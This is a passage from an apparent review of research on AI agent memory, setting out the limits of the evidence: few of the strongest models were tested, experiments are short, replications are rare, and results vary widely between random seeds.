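There is little evidence on the strongest current models. FGSE used GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. More recent experiments include Tether's with gpt-6-luna and Hippo's with GPT-5.6 Sol. Mishra and Mishra did their main experiments with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found the same pattern in a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5. Only the experiment on physical tasks used GPT-6 Astra, and it didn't test a safeguard. The two inputs that matter most in the break-even formula, the share of bad candidates and the harm each one does, could both be different with the strongest models.

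The experiments are also short compared with the months or years an agent might keep a memory. Hippo's sequence had 450 tasks, and Eko's agents spent 30 hours on their island. GitHub's figures come from real users but don't follow individual entries over time. The longest records of people maintaining a large library still come from XCON and the laboratory systems built on ripple-down rules, which ran for years but contained no language model.

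Other groups have rarely repeated these experiments. The nearest substitute is a comparison in which researchers test an older method against their own. ReasoningBank has had mixed results in several of these. It did worse than an agent with no memory in Hippo's sequence of programming tasks, but a version of it did better than such an agent in EDV's test on new customer-service tasks. Researchers have little incentive to tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so an unfavourable result in such a comparison is weaker evidence than a failed replication by a neutral group.

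Variation between random seeds is another reason to be cautious about single results. When Mishra and Mishra repeated their tests of a memory that searches past sessions, its success on facts that had changed ranged from 30% to 95% across models, and two runs that differed only in random seed were as much as 45 percentage points apart.
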